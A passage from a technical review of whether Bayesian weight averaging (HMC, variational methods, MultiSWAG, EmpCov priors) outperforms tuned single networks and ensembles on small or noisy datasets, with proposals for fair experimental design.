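This result is direct evidence against any general claim that averaging beats the single best fit when data are scarce. Averaging did worse with little data, where its supporters expect the largest gain, and the difference disappeared as data accumulated. But the comparison covers only one architecture. It also reports only accuracy, so averaging may still have had the better log loss. The labels were clean, so the comparison doesn't show whether averaging would have helped if some had been wrong.

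The XOR experiment could not have revealed this problem, because its network had two inputs and its 220 training points spread out in both directions, so the data constrained every first-layer weight. The ratio of examples to input dimensions may therefore be a better warning sign than the ratio of examples to weights. Images, spectra and genetic data often have far more input dimensions than a small study has examples.

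### Why MAP solutions and ensembles escape

Weight decay and the starting point of training both help explain why MAP solutions ignore directions in which the training data do not vary. Without weight decay, training does not move the weights in these directions, so they stay at their initial values. Standard initial values are small, and Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues found that networks trained without weight decay were still fairly robust. Starting from larger random weights made the networks less robust to most corruptions.

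A deep ensemble averages several such solutions, whose outputs barely depend on the undetermined directions. Its members still differ in the directions the data constrain, because they settled in different modes. So the ensemble keeps much of the benefit of averaging without the random weights that harm the HMC average. Monte Carlo dropout is similar, since all its variants come from one trained network.

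Variational inference with independent Gaussians avoids this problem only partly. For a dead pixel, it can match the prior exactly, so it has the same weakness as HMC. It does better with two pixels that are always equal. Suppose the prior gives each weight a variance of 1, and the data add a precision of 98 along the direction of $w_1+w_2$. The exact posterior still has a variance of 1 along $w_1-w_2$. The independent approximation gives each weight a variance of 0.02, so its variance along $w_1-w_2$ is also 0.02. In this case, its tendency to understate uncertainty makes it more robust.

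Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues conclude that Bayesian methods may do well on corrupted data because they approximate the posterior poorly. This is a plausible explanation for the success of MultiSWAG, which Wilson and Izmailov tested on CIFAR-10 images with increasing amounts of Gaussian blur. On heavily blurred images, MultiSWAG had a clearly lower log loss than deep ensembles, even when both used many training runs. On lightly blurred images, its advantage was largest with only a few runs.

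MultiSWAG fits its Gaussians to weights from late in training. Weight decay and small initial values keep those weights close to zero in directions that the training data leave undetermined, so each Gaussian is narrow there. MultiSWAG therefore varies the weights within each solution mostly in directions that affect the training predictions. The HMC average, by contrast, was especially vulnerable to blur and noise. The results on blurred images are good evidence that MultiSWAG works in practice, but they do not support exact averaging under the standard prior.

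### Repairing the prior or cooling the posterior

Since the undetermined weights keep their prior distribution, one remedy is to change that distribution. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues propose the EmpCov prior, which gives the first-layer weights of each hidden unit the distribution

$$w\sim\mathcal N(0,\;a\Sigma+\epsilon I).$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, $a$ sets the overall scale and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number. If the inputs do not vary along a direction $c$, then $\Sigma c=0$ and the prior variance of $c\cdot w$ is only $\epsilon$. Networks drawn from the posterior are then nearly insensitive to changes along $c$, as the MAP solution is. The prior uses the training inputs but not their labels. For a convolutional network, $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the image patches.

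With this prior, the HMC average became competitive with deep ensembles for the fully connected network on MNIST and the convolutional network on CIFAR-10. For a convolutional network on MNIST, it raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 32.7% to 58.3% but did little against fog or brightness, which add a roughly constant amount to every pixel. Adding a constant $k$ to every pixel changes a filter's output by $k$ times the sum of the filter's weights, so Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues designed a second prior that keeps this sum close to zero. That prior greatly improved accuracy under fog and brightness but did not help with Gaussian noise.

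The EmpCov prior can also reduce accuracy when variation in the training inputs is misleading. In one test, ten added pixels revealed the correct class in training but not at test time. These pixels varied a lot in training, so the prior allowed them large weights. The fully connected network's accuracy fell from 90.8% with the standard prior to 87.0% with EmpCov.

The comparison on 50 to 1,000 images did not include EmpCov, although EmpCov may matter most on small datasets. With 100 training images, $\Sigma$ has at most 99 directions with any variance, so the prior would keep the weights close to zero along the other 685. This should bring the average's accuracy closer to the MAP solution's. It would also remove most of the average's uncertainty about features that happen to be missing from the 100 images, and some of those features may be useful.

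A cold posterior has a related effect. Raising a Gaussian prior with variance $\alpha^2$ to the power $1/T$ gives a Gaussian with variance $T\alpha^2$. At $T=0.001$, the weights that the data don't determine therefore have about a thirtieth of their usual standard deviation. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues tested this on MNIST digits with added Gaussian noise. With noise of standard deviation 3, ordinary training gave an accuracy of nearly 60%, while single networks drawn from the posterior at $T=1$ reached only about 20%. Sampling at $T=0.001$ raised accuracy to about the level of ordinary training, but averaging the networks drawn at $T=1$ did not.

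Cooling is a less specific remedy than changing the prior, because it also narrows the posterior in directions where the spread may be useful. In the later experiments by Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, a temperature of 0.01 helped against some kinds of noise but made results worse on brightened and striped digits, with little improvement overall. The effect also depends on the version of temperature used. A temperature applied only to the likelihood, as in Aitchison's experiments, would leave the undetermined weights unchanged, since the likelihood does not depend on them.

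## Running a fair comparison on small datasets

On 50 clean images of digits, averaging was 13 percentage points less accurate than a single fit. On CIFAR-100 with a fifth of the labels reshuffled, averaging over several solutions removed the rise in error that the wrong labels had caused. Neither experiment varied the number of examples and the amount of noise together, but the claim is about their combination. A fair test has to vary both, put as much effort into the competing methods as into averaging, and score every method against correct labels.

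### What would count against the claim

Let $G(n,\eta)$ be the log loss of a well-tuned single fit minus the log loss of the average over weights, when both train on $n$ examples with a fraction $\eta$ of the labels flipped. If the claim is right, $G$ is positive when $n$ is small and $\eta$ is large, and it shrinks as $n$ grows or $\eta$ falls. A value of zero or less at small $n$ and large $\eta$ would refute the claim. A positive value that stayed the same everywhere would show that averaging helps, but not that it helps more when data are noisy or scarce.

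Four cells of the grid are enough to illustrate the calculation. The gains here are invented.

| Training examples | Gain, clean labels | Gain, 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 1,600 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Flipping labels increases the gain from averaging by 0.07 with 100 examples and by 0.01 with 1,600. The difference of 0.06 is the interaction between label noise and dataset size, which an experiment that varied only one of them could not detect.

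Noise effectively makes data scarcer, so averaging may give a larger gain under noise only because of that scarcity. With two classes, when a share $\eta$ of labels is flipped, a label near the decision boundary carries only $(1-2\eta)^2$ of its usual information about the network's output, and labels farther away lose even more. At 30% flips that factor is 0.16, so 625 noisy labels carry about as much information as 100 clean ones. It is therefore useful to test both sample sizes. If $G$ is about the same for 625 noisy examples as for 100 clean ones, averaging helps with noise only to the extent that noise makes data scarcer.

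Experimenters should test input noise in its own grid, with separate runs for errors in the training inputs, in the test inputs and in both, because averaging behaves very differently in the three cases. They should also choose in advance which scores to use and which cells will decide the comparison, because with 16 cells, two scores and half a dozen competing methods, averaging will score better in some cell by chance.

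### Clean labels for the test set

Wrong labels in the test set blur the comparison. If a two-class model has true accuracy $a$ and a share $\eta$ of the test labels is flipped at random, its measured accuracy is

$$a(1-\eta)+(1-a)\eta=\eta+(1-2\eta)\,a.$$

If 20% of the test labels are flipped, models with true accuracies of 90% and 85% score 74% and 71%. The ranking stays the same, but the gap shrinks from five points to three. If the two models disagree on a tenth of the cases, separating them by two standard errors would take about 160 test cases with clean labels, or about 440 with noisy ones.

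Log loss is more fragile, because flipped test labels can reverse the ranking of models. When the true class is beyond doubt, a model that gives it a probability of 0.99 has a lower log loss on correct labels than a more cautious model that gives it 0.80, but it can have a higher log loss overall if enough labels are flipped.

| Probability of the true class | Log loss, clean test labels | Log loss, 20% flipped | Log loss, 20% flipped, forecast adjusted |
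|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.501 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.536 |

The cautious model scores better on noisy labels, although it is worse at predicting the truth. Averages tend to be more cautious than single fits, so a noisy test set can make them look better than they are. Anyone who knows the flip rate can correct for this by using the flip formula from the section on wrong labels to convert each forecast of the true class into a forecast of the recorded label before scoring it. The last column shows that this puts the models back in the right order, but with a much smaller gap between them.

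The simplest design takes a dataset with reliable labels and corrupts only those in the training part. The cases held out from that part for tuning should be just as noisy, because someone with 200 unreliable labels has no clean ones for choosing a weight decay.

### Rivals with the same advantages

The choice of regulariser can make as much difference to a single network as averaging does. Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014) trained one architecture on the MNIST digits with several regularisers, tuning each on held-out images. The test error was 1.62% with weight decay, 1.35% with a cap on the weights entering each unit, and 1.05% with both the cap and dropout. A comparison that used only weight decay would have overstated the error of a good single network by more than 50%.

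They also showed that a setting chosen at one sample size may fail at another. With the dropout rate fixed, dropout gave no improvement on training sets of 100 or 500 digits, where overfitting was worst. With larger training sets, the gain grew and then declined.

The right strength of weight decay changes with sample size even when the prior does not. Dividing the MAP objective by $n$ gives

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n-\log p(y_i\mid x_i,w)+\frac{|w|^2}{2\alpha^2 n}.$$

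Much software minimises an average loss plus a fixed penalty. To represent the same prior, that penalty must be 80 times stronger with 100 examples than with 8,000. The single fit therefore needs its weight decay and stopping time retuned in every cell of the grid, and the width of the prior used for the average should be retuned there too.

Tuning on so few cases is unreliable. If 20 of 100 examples are set aside and the true accuracy is 80%, the measured accuracy has a standard error of nine percentage points. Five-fold cross-validation reduces this to about four by using every example for checking once, and the model can then be refit on all 100. Weight averaging would have a practical advantage here if it did well with a default prior, but showing this requires results for both tuned and untuned versions.

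The single network and the averaged one must use the same noise model. The cleanest design is to train four networks, pairing each likelihood (the standard one or one that allows for flipped labels) with both a single fit and an average. This shows how much of any improvement comes from the likelihood and how much from averaging. A fifth comparison, using the single network with its probabilities rescaled on held-out data, would show whether averaging does anything beyond making the predictions less confident.

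The test should also include a deep ensemble. If the ensemble matches the sampled average, the benefit comes from combining networks, and the Bayesian weights add little.

Gaussian processes are useful for another reason. As the number of hidden units grows, a Bayesian network with suitably scaled priors turns into a Gaussian process, a result due to Neal. For regression with Gaussian noise, its average has an exact formula. With zero prior mean, the predicted mean at a new input $x$ is

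$$k(x)^\top(K+\sigma^2I)^{-1}y,$$

where $y$ holds the training targets, $K$ the prior covariances between the function's values at the training inputs, and $k(x)$ their covariances with its value at $x$. For 200 examples a computer solves this almost instantly. A Gaussian process thus provides a Bayesian average free of sampling error, although over a different family of functions from a small network's.

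Gaussian processes are strong competitors on small regression tasks. Bayer, Karl and colleagues (2015) wrote in *Fast Adaptive Weight Noise* that weight decay and dropout had not yet made neural networks significantly better than Gaussian processes or random forests when training cases were few. Their own method propagates means and variances through the layers instead of sampling weights, and they describe its results as competitive with Gaussian processes. They did not vary the noise in their experiments. Similar performance is a reason for someone with a small dataset to consider the Gaussian process, which is the simpler method.

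Random forests, which average many decision trees, and boosted trees, which add trees one after another to correct earlier errors, are the usual choices for such tables. *When are Deep Networks really better than Decision Forests* (Xu, Kinfu and colleagues, 2021) compared forests with ordinary networks on 72 tabular datasets, using eight training sample sizes for each, from five times the number of classes up to the whole training fold of as many as 8,000 cases. Results varied widely between datasets. At the larger sizes, forests tended to be more accurate and networks better calibrated, meaning that their predicted probabilities were closer to the observed frequencies. At small sizes, forests appeared to be better calibrated.

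The study by Xu and colleagues is a good model for the sample-size half of the grid, with one flaw. They tuned each method on the full dataset and kept those settings at every smaller size. The networks trained on ten or fifty cases therefore used settings that no one could have found with so little data, and that may not have suited them. The study did not include a Bayesian neural network or vary the noise.

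### How many splits

Small datasets give unstable results, and the usual error bars make them look steadier than they are. When experimenters split the same 300 records at random 20 times, the training sets overlap heavily, so the 20 results are not independent. A correction proposed by Nadeau and Bengio replaces the usual variance of the mean difference, $S^2/J$ for $J$ splits, with

$$S^2\left(\frac1J+\frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}\right),$$

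where $S^2$ is the variance of the difference between two methods across splits. For 20 splits of 90% and 10%, this makes the standard error 1.8 times as large. For ten splits into halves it makes it 3.3 times as large. More splits cannot remove the second term, because they add no new records.

Drawing small training sets from a large dataset avoids the problem. From 20,000 records, for example, one could keep 5,000 for testing and draw 50 training sets of 200 from the rest. If no two training sets share a record, the variation between them is a reliable measure of how much luck is involved. Every method should use the same 50 sets, and the analysis should use the differences between methods on each set.

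This experiment takes little enough computing time to be practical on small networks. Testing four sample sizes and four noise levels, with 50 training sets for each combination, requires sampling 800 posteriors. At 20 minutes each, the time Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues needed on the protein data, one machine would finish in about 11 days.

### Early networks and two competitions

Early comparisons favoured Bayesian networks, but against weaker alternatives or in less controlled conditions than these. Javid and colleagues report in *Compromise-free Bayesian neural networks* that Neal found networks sampled with HMC consistently predicted better than networks of the same size trained by backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients. Using the same size for both is questionable, since a single network fitted to a small dataset may do best with fewer units than an average over many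 networks can use.

In 1993, MacKay won a competition to predict a building's energy use from weather and time. His networks used automatic relevance determination, which learns a separate prior width for each input's weights from the data. If an input is useless, its width shrinks and the input has little effect on the prediction. The competition compared his networks only with the other entries, and nobody varied the noise. The win showed that a skilled modeller could do very well with a Bayesian network, but not how much of the benefit came from averaging and how much from the learned widths, which a single network can also use.

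The NIPS 2003 feature selection challenge was a harder test. Its organisers supplied five two-class problems with between 100 and 6,000 training cases and between 500 and 100,000 inputs, many of them irrelevant inputs added on purpose. Radford Neal and Jianguo Zhang won with entries that first reduced the number of inputs and then relied largely on Bayesian neural networks. The challenge did not vary how many labels were wrong or how badly inputs were mismeasured, which are different problems from irrelevant inputs.

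In a follow-up to the contest, reported in *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman gave the same reduced sets of inputs to Bayesian networks, random forests, boosted trees, and boosted and bagged networks. (Bagging trains each network on a random resample of the data and averages the results, much like a deep ensemble.) The Bayesian networks had the best average rank but took hours to run instead of minutes. This is some of the better evidence that posterior averaging adds something to plain ensembling when there are few cases, though an average rank over five datasets is weak evidence for a general rule.

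### Gene splicing, where dropout closed most of the gap

Srivastava and colleagues chose to test their method against Bayesian neural networks on a problem where data were scarce and Bayesian neural networks had already done well. When a cell assembles a gene's message, it can include or leave out certain segments of the gene, called exons. The task is to predict how this differs between tissues. The dataset has 3,665 exons, 1,014 input features and four mouse tissue types, and the network predicts the probabilities of three outcomes for each tissue.

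The score, called code quality, is

$$\sum_i\sum_t\sum_s p_{its}\log_2\frac{q_{its}}{\bar p_s},$$

where $p$ is the measured probability of outcome $s$ for exon $i$ in tissue $t$, $q$ is the prediction and $\bar p_s$ is the average frequency of that outcome. It equals the reduction in log loss, in bits, compared with always forecasting the average frequencies. Higher is better.

| Method | Code quality (bits) |
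|---|---|
| Network with early stopping | 440 |
| Regression on reduced inputs | 463 |
| Support vector machine on reduced inputs | 487 |
| Network with dropout | 567 |
| Bayesian network | 623 |

The Bayesian network gained 183 bits over a network that used early stopping alone. Dropout gained 127 bits over the same baseline, so 69% of the apparent benefit of a Bayesian treatment was available from a better regulariser.

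It was probably not available from the averaging implicit in dropout, either. Dropout can be read as an approximate average over many thinned networks, but it normally predicts with one network whose weights are scaled down. On MNIST, Srivastava and colleagues had to average about 50 randomly thinned networks to match that single network, and averaging more improved the result by less than one standard deviation.

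The remaining 56 bits are still a respectable lead, but they don't measure the effect of averaging alone, because the Bayesian network had a few tens of hidden units while the other had thousands. The Bayesian result, like the first three in the table, came from an earlier study by Xiong and colleagues. Srivastava and colleagues averaged their results over the same five folds, so the figures are comparable, but neither study added noise or included a deep ensemble.

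### Boston housing and the evidence

Computation is less likely to explain a poor result on the Boston housing data, because Javid and colleagues sampled the full posteriors of small networks. They used nested sampling, which also let them calculate the evidence for each model. They made ten random splits of the 506 records of districts and their house prices, each with 253 records for training and 253 for testing. Their 49 models had up to four hidden layers and differed in the type of hidden unit and the prior. Some had a fixed noise level and prior width, while others had priors on both and learned them from the data.

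The table shows some of the results. Prices are scaled to have a variance of 1, so always predicting the mean price would give a squared error of about 1.

| Model | Noise level and prior width | Log evidence | Test squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Fixed | −294.2 | 0.342 |
| Linear | Learned | −201.2 | 0.342 |
| 4 tanh units | Fixed | −287.6 | 0.271 |
| 4 ReLU units | Fixed | −281.3 | 0.234 |
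| 4 tanh units | Learned, widths separate for each layer | −121.9 | 0.198 |
| Two layers of 4 tanh units | Learned, widths separate for each layer | −115.4 | 0.179 |

Across all the networks, higher evidence went with lower test error, mostly because of differences between groups. Among networks with fixed noise and prior widths and the same type of hidden unit, the evidence did not help identify which size would predict best. The two linear models did not follow the overall trend. Learning the noise level raised the evidence by a factor of $e^{93}$ but left the squared error unchanged. For a linear model, a better noise level mainly changes the width of the forecasts. This does not affect squared error, but it would probably have improved log loss.

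The best single model had a test error of 0.1791. Javid and colleagues also combined models, weighting each by its evidence, and the best of these ensembles had a test error of 0.1732. This is a 3% improvement, compared with 27% from learning the noise and prior widths of the network with four tanh units. The 0.0059 difference is also smaller than the 0.0081 uncertainty they quote for the best single model's error. Both test errors are the lowest of many on the test data, so neither is an unbiased estimate of the error a user would get.

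The weight each network gets in such an ensemble is also uncertain. The log evidence has an error of 1.7 for the two-layer network in the table and 2.1 for a similar three-layer network. An increase of 2 in log evidence multiplies a network's weight in the ensemble by about seven. The ensemble may still work well, because the two networks have almost the same test error and it matters little which gets more weight.

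The study by Javid and colleagues cannot show whether averaging is more robust to noise than a tuned single fit, because all 49 of its models were averages. It also did not vary the noise or the number of records. It provides good evidence that learning the noise level is worthwhile on 253 records, but weak evidence that averaging over architectures adds to the benefit.

### How the evidence can mislead

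Choosing a model by its evidence leaves every record free for training, but the choice can be badly wrong when data are scarce. Lotfi and colleagues show this with 100 noisy points generated from a sum of sine and cosine waves with nine frequencies. They compared a model that allowed all nine frequencies with a simpler one that allowed only three and could not represent the true curve. The richer model fitted the curve much better, but its log evidence was 28.9, against 53.8 for the simpler model, a ratio of about 65 billion to one in favour of the simpler model.

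The trouble came from the model's prior, which gave all the coefficients the same wide spread even though the true ones became smaller at higher frequencies. The richer model's early predictions were therefore poor, which lowered its evidence. After about 50 points it predicted better than the simpler model, but its evidence did not overtake the simpler model's until there were 297. Between those sizes, someone who trusted the evidence would have picked the worse model. When Lotfi and colleagues scored only the points after the first 84, the richer model scored higher. A prior with the right spread for each frequency also solved the problem.

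The evidence can depend strongly on parts of the prior that have almost no effect on predictions. If the data determine a weight well, its contribution to the evidence is roughly proportional to its posterior width divided by its prior width. Making the prior ten times wider barely changes the posterior but lowers the log evidence by $\log10\approx2.3$ for one such weight, or about 230 for 100 of them.

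Lotfi and colleagues saw the practical effect in 25 image networks trained on CIFAR-100. With a narrow prior, networks with higher evidence tended to be more accurate. With wider priors, this correlation became negative, although the networks' accuracy hardly changed. They used the Laplace approximation, which adds errors, partly by penalising large numbers of weights. In a separate comparison on CIFAR-10, the evidence agreed with test performance on small training sets but not on larger ones, so scarce data alone does not make the evidence useless.

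The evidence is also poorly matched to the purpose of averaging, because it measures how well a single sampled network typically fits the data, regardless of how much the sampled networks disagree. Two priors can have the same evidence even if one leads to many copies of a single solution and the other to solutions whose mistakes cancel when averaged.

MacKay found that using separate prior widths for different layers improved both the predictions and the match between evidence and test error, and Javid and colleagues found similar results. Lotfi and colleagues accept that a mismatch is a reason to re-examine the model, but warn that searching ever more widely for higher evidence is another way to overfit. A fair comparison may use the evidence as one way to tune the average, but should judge the methods by their performance on held-out cases.

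### The HMC study on five small tables and three large datasets

The most thorough comparison of a sampled posterior with ordinary training is the HMC study by Izmailov and colleagues. For small data, it used five regression datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection at the University of California, Irvine. Each dataset was split at random 20 times, with 90% of the records used for training. This gave training sets of 277 records for Yacht, 455 for Boston, 691 for Energy, 927 for Concrete and 10,740 for Naval. The network had one hidden layer of 50 units and predicted both a mean and a standard deviation, so its estimated noise level could vary between inputs.

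The single fit was a credible baseline because it used the same architecture and noise model as HMC, and Izmailov and colleagues tuned its weight decay, step size and training length on separate splits. For Yacht and Boston, they chose a weight decay 100 times weaker than the one implied by the HMC prior. The best penalty for a single fit need not be the best prior for an average, so forcing the same prior on both methods can make the comparison unfair. They also compared HMC with a sampler that uses gradients without an acceptance test, SWAG, a variational method, and a method that averages within a small subspace of the weights. They copied the results for the last three from an earlier paper.

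HMC matched or beat every competing method in log loss on all five datasets, often by a wide margin, and usually did so in squared error too. On Boston, its squared error was slightly worse than SWAG's and the subspace method's, but its log loss was much better. These results support the claim that averaging helps on small datasets, and they are stronger evidence than most because both sides were tuned and used the same likelihood. Each HMC run used a single chain and kept 90 iterations, so the result did not depend on exhaustive sampling.

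However, the methods compared on these tables did not include a deep ensemble, Gaussian process or tree method. Izmailov and colleagues also did not add noise to the training data or vary the number of records within a dataset. Comparing results on Yacht and Naval cannot isolate the effect of dataset size, because the two tasks differ in many other ways.

The larger experiments did include ensembles, of 50 networks each. On CIFAR-10, Izmailov and colleagues trained every method on the same 40,960 images.

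| Method | Test accuracy | Passes through the training data |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 83.4% | 500 |
| Variational inference | 86.5% | 800 |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5% | 25,000 |
| Batch-based sampler (SGLD) | 89.3% | 10,000 |
| HMC | 89.6% | about 20 million per chain |

The ensemble achieved 81% of HMC's improvement over a single network, with about 800 times less computation than one HMC chain. The batch-based sampler achieved 95% with even less computation. Each HMC sample took roughly an hour, so one chain took about 12 days. Izmailov and colleagues say they used HMC to learn how exact averaging behaves, and that it is impractical for most real uses.

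HMC also had the best accuracy and log loss on CIFAR-100 and on IMDB, a set of film reviews labelled as positive or negative. IMDB took much less computation, at 105 seconds per sample. Its accuracy stayed between 86.3% and 86.9% when the Gaussian prior was replaced with a mixture of two Gaussians or a heavier-tailed logistic distribution. In shorter runs on CIFAR-10 and IMDB, HMC beat the single network at every prior width tested. This matters when scarce data make tuning difficult, because a method that works over a wide range of settings loses less when it is tuned badly. The experiment would have to be repeated on a few hundred cases to confirm this benefit, since the prior matters more with so few data.

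None of the methods in this comparison used data augmentation. Leaving it out gives the posterior a clear meaning, but removes one of the most effective ways to keep a single fit from overfitting. The original 20-layer residual network, trained once with simple flips and crops, was about 91% accurate. The figures are not strictly comparable, because that network differed in its details and was trained on all 50,000 images. Still, they suggest that a practitioner's best single network might have matched HMC. To show what averaging adds to good practice, a comparison has to include a single network trained with the usual techniques, such as augmentation.

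### Small classification tables and recent tests

Classification results on small tables are closer. *Bayesian Neural Network Versus Ex-Post Calibration For Prediction Uncertainty* (Borgohain, Ackermann and Loaiza-Maya, 2022) used 20 UCI datasets, most with between 194 and about 8,000 cases, and turned each into a two-class problem. The networks had two hidden layers of four units. The paper compared a variational average with the same network trained ordinarily with early stopping, and with three versions of the ordinarily trained network whose probabilities were recalibrated on held-out cases.

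The variational average had the best mean rank in log loss. The five methods differed significantly overall, but the variational average's lead over the ordinary network was not clearly significant. Recalibration sometimes made the log loss worse, probably because the held-out sets were so small. On a simulated problem with 8,000 training cases, the variational average scored 0.375 and the ordinary network 0.376. A near-tie is expected with so many examples and so few weights.

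The average had a uniform prior, and with only four units per layer there was little overfitting for it to prevent, so a better prior or a larger network might have widened its lead over the single fit. The single fit had early stopping but no tuned weight decay, and adding it might have narrowed the lead. Borgohain and colleagues did not test an ensemble or vary the noise.

Work from 2025 and 2026 has improved the samplers more than the comparisons. Yallup compared samplers with one another, while Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues compared theirs with deep ensembles but focused mainly on the speed and quality of sampling. Toure and Stephens varied the share of wrong labels but not the size of their training sets, and Saran and colleagues used a single pattern of wrong labels. None of these experiments compared the average with a tuned single fit across combinations of small sample sizes and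 noise levels, so $G(n,\eta)$ remains unmeasured at small $n$ and high $\eta$, where the claim predicts that it should be largest.

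## Whether averaging can stand in for more data

Even a clear gain in log loss would not show that averaging removes neural networks' need for large amounts of data. Averaging can make up for missing examples only to the extent that fitting a single set of weights left information in the existing examples unused. Pretraining, which brings in information from outside the task, has reduced the need for data more.

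### The argument and its parts

Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, lists the need for large amounts of data as the first of ten challenges for the field, arguing that data are never infinite and that networks generalise well only when they have many examples similar to the new cases. The network that made deep learning famous in 2012 had 60 million parameters and was trained on about a million images in roughly a thousand categories.

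People seem to need far less data. Someone told that a "schmister" is a sister between the ages of 10 and 21 can work out at once whether a friend has one. Seven-month-old infants can pick up abstract, language-like rules from two minutes of unlabelled examples. Marcus also cites neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's worry that such networks might need exponentially more labelled data to recognise objects from new viewpoints. Marcus concludes that deep learning is often not an ideal solution when data are limited.

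This argument contains two claims, that networks overfit small samples and that they need more examples than people do. Yallup and colleagues add a third claim in response to a version of the argument, that noise increases the need for data because the network has to see enough examples to average the noise out. Averaging over weights is relevant to each claim in a different way.

### Overfitting on small samples

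Neural networks can memorise their training labels. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) shows that standard image classifiers trained on random labels fit them easily. It also proves that a two-layer network can fit any set of labels once it has more parameters than data points. But a network that fits every training label can still predict well on new cases.

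In *Modern Neural Networks Generalize on Small Data Sets*, Olson, Wyner and Berk (2018) tested neural networks on 116 real datasets with a median of 601 cases. The networks had ten hidden layers of 100 units and, on average, about 155 parameters per training case. They all used the same settings, without tuning. A random forest was more accurate on 72 of the datasets, and its average accuracy over all 116 was 2.4 percentage points higher. Dropout reduced the gap to 1.5 points. This disadvantage is real but smaller than one might expect from networks that usually fit their training data perfectly.

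Olson and colleagues' explanation is that a large network already does some averaging. In a simulated problem with 400 points and noisy labels, they split the last layer of one trained network into eight sub-networks whose outputs add up to the original output. Each sub-network fitted all the training points and got between 79% and 82% of new cases right, while the whole network got 85%. The sub-networks' errors had an average correlation of 60%, so some of their mistakes cancelled. This averaging may reduce the benefit of averaging over the posterior, although the two are not the same. But Olson and colleagues compared only accuracy, and a network that fits noisy labels perfectly may still be badly overconfident.

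Results on small image datasets are mixed. *Large Neural Networks Learning from Scratch with Very Few Data* (2022) trained three image networks without augmentation, explicit regularisation or pretrained weights. The two larger networks consistently did better than the smallest, contrary to the rule that bigger models need more data. But Xu and colleagues, who sampled up to 10,000 images or sound recordings, found that random forests outperformed neural networks on the smallest samples but did worse on larger ones.

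*Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data* (Chatterjee and Sudijono, 2024) proves a theorem that suggests how little data a network could need in principle. The training data are $n$ random whole numbers between 1 and $N$, each labelled as prime or not, and the chosen network is the one with the shortest description that fits them all. The chance that this network misclassifies a new number is at most of order $(\ln N)/n$, so squaring $N$ only doubles the number of examples needed for the same guarantee. The result concerns a single network, and the saving comes from preferring short descriptions, which acts like a strong prior. Ordinary training does not search for the network with the shortest description, so the guarantee does not carry over to networks trained in the usual way.

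### What a noisy label costs

Some of the need for data has nothing to do with how anyone fits the network. Suppose the two classes are equally common and a share $\eta$ of the labels is flipped at random. Information theory gives the amount that each recorded label reveals about the true one, in bits:

$$C(\eta)=1+\eta\log_2\eta+(1-\eta)\log_2(1-\eta).$$

| Share of labels flipped | Bits per label | Noisy labels per clean label |
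|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| 20% | 0.28 | 3.6 |
| 30% | 0.12 | 8.4 |
| 40% | 0.03 | 34 |

At a 20% flip rate, about 3.6 noisy labels carry as much information as one clean label when the input determines the true class. Near a decision boundary, where even a clean label is close to a coin toss, the factor $(1-2\eta)^2$ used earlier gives a lower figure of 2.8 noisy labels.

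Suppose a classifier has one input, and its output switches from 0 to 1 at one of 1,024 equally likely thresholds. Identifying the threshold takes $\log_2 1{,}024=10$ bits. Ten clean labels are enough if we choose each input to halve the remaining candidates. With 20% of labels flipped, no method can find the threshold reliably with fewer than about 36 labels.

Averaging over weights cannot get round this limit. The posterior is computed from the recorded labels and the prior, and no calculation can restore the information about the true function that the label flips removed. When the model is correct, the average can make full use of the information that remains, as the proof of its optimality implies.

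Yallup and colleagues' complaint that demanding more data is ad hoc is therefore fair only where a single fit ignores information already in the data, because noise itself increases the amount of data every learner needs. Yallup and colleagues also argue that more data is an inadequate defence for anyone who wants to draw fine conclusions from the largest models and datasets. Some errors do survive any amount of data, such as the flattened slope that noisy training inputs produce, but averaging over weights does not reduce this flattening.

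### Overcoming noise with large samples

Ordinary networks can remain accurate under extreme label noise when more labels are available. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, added randomly labelled images to a fixed set of correctly labelled ones. On the MNIST digits, a convolutional network reached 91% accuracy with 100 random labels for every clean one. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 85% with ten random labels per clean one. The test labels were clean, and the networks used neither a noise model nor averaging over weights.

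The network needed a larger training set to tolerate more label noise. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, it needed about 2,000 clean labels when there were ten random labels for each clean one, and about 10,000 when there were fifty. Counting the random labels, the training sets had about 22,000 and 510,000 examples.

Noisier labels each carry less information, so some increase in the number needed is unavoidable. With ten random labels per clean one, 18% of all labels are correct, since a tenth of the random ones are right by chance, and each label carries about 0.044 bits about the true class. With fifty, 12% are correct and each carries about 0.0024 bits. The two training sets therefore contain roughly 1,000 and 1,200 bits in total. Between these noise levels, the number of labels rose 23-fold but the total information rose by only about a quarter, so most of the extra labels were unavoidable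 and a better method of averaging would have reduced their number only slightly.

These results do not carry over to a dataset of 200 cases. Rolnick and colleagues found a critical number of clean labels, below which training failed, and this number rose slightly faster than the ratio of random to clean labels. Their method also needs the correct class to be the most common label for each kind of image. It worked when the errors favoured particular wrong classes, but only while the correct class was still at least slightly more common than any of them.

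### Gains expressed as extra examples

A difference in log loss is hard to judge by itself. A more useful figure is the number of examples that a single fit would need to match the average. If $L_{\text{avg}}(n)$ and $L_{\text{single}}(n)$ are the losses of the two methods on $n$ examples, that number is the $n^*$ for which

$$L_{\text{single}}(n^*)=L_{\text{avg}}(n).$$

Experimenters measure only a few sample sizes, so they have to interpolate between them. *Nothing from Something* (2026) did this to measure how much pretraining on web text helps a language model learn to handle the number zero from a few examples. For each accuracy the pretrained model reached, the paper estimated how many examples an untrained model would need by drawing straight lines between measured points on a logarithmic scale of sample size. The untrained model consistently needed more examples.

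The earlier HMC results on small sets of MNIST digits allow the same calculation for averaging. The MAP solution was 74.3% accurate with 100 images. The average was 65.4% accurate with 100 images and 90.3% accurate with 1,000. On a logarithmic scale, 74.3% lies 36% of the way between them, so the average would have needed about

$$100\times10^{0.36}\approx230$$

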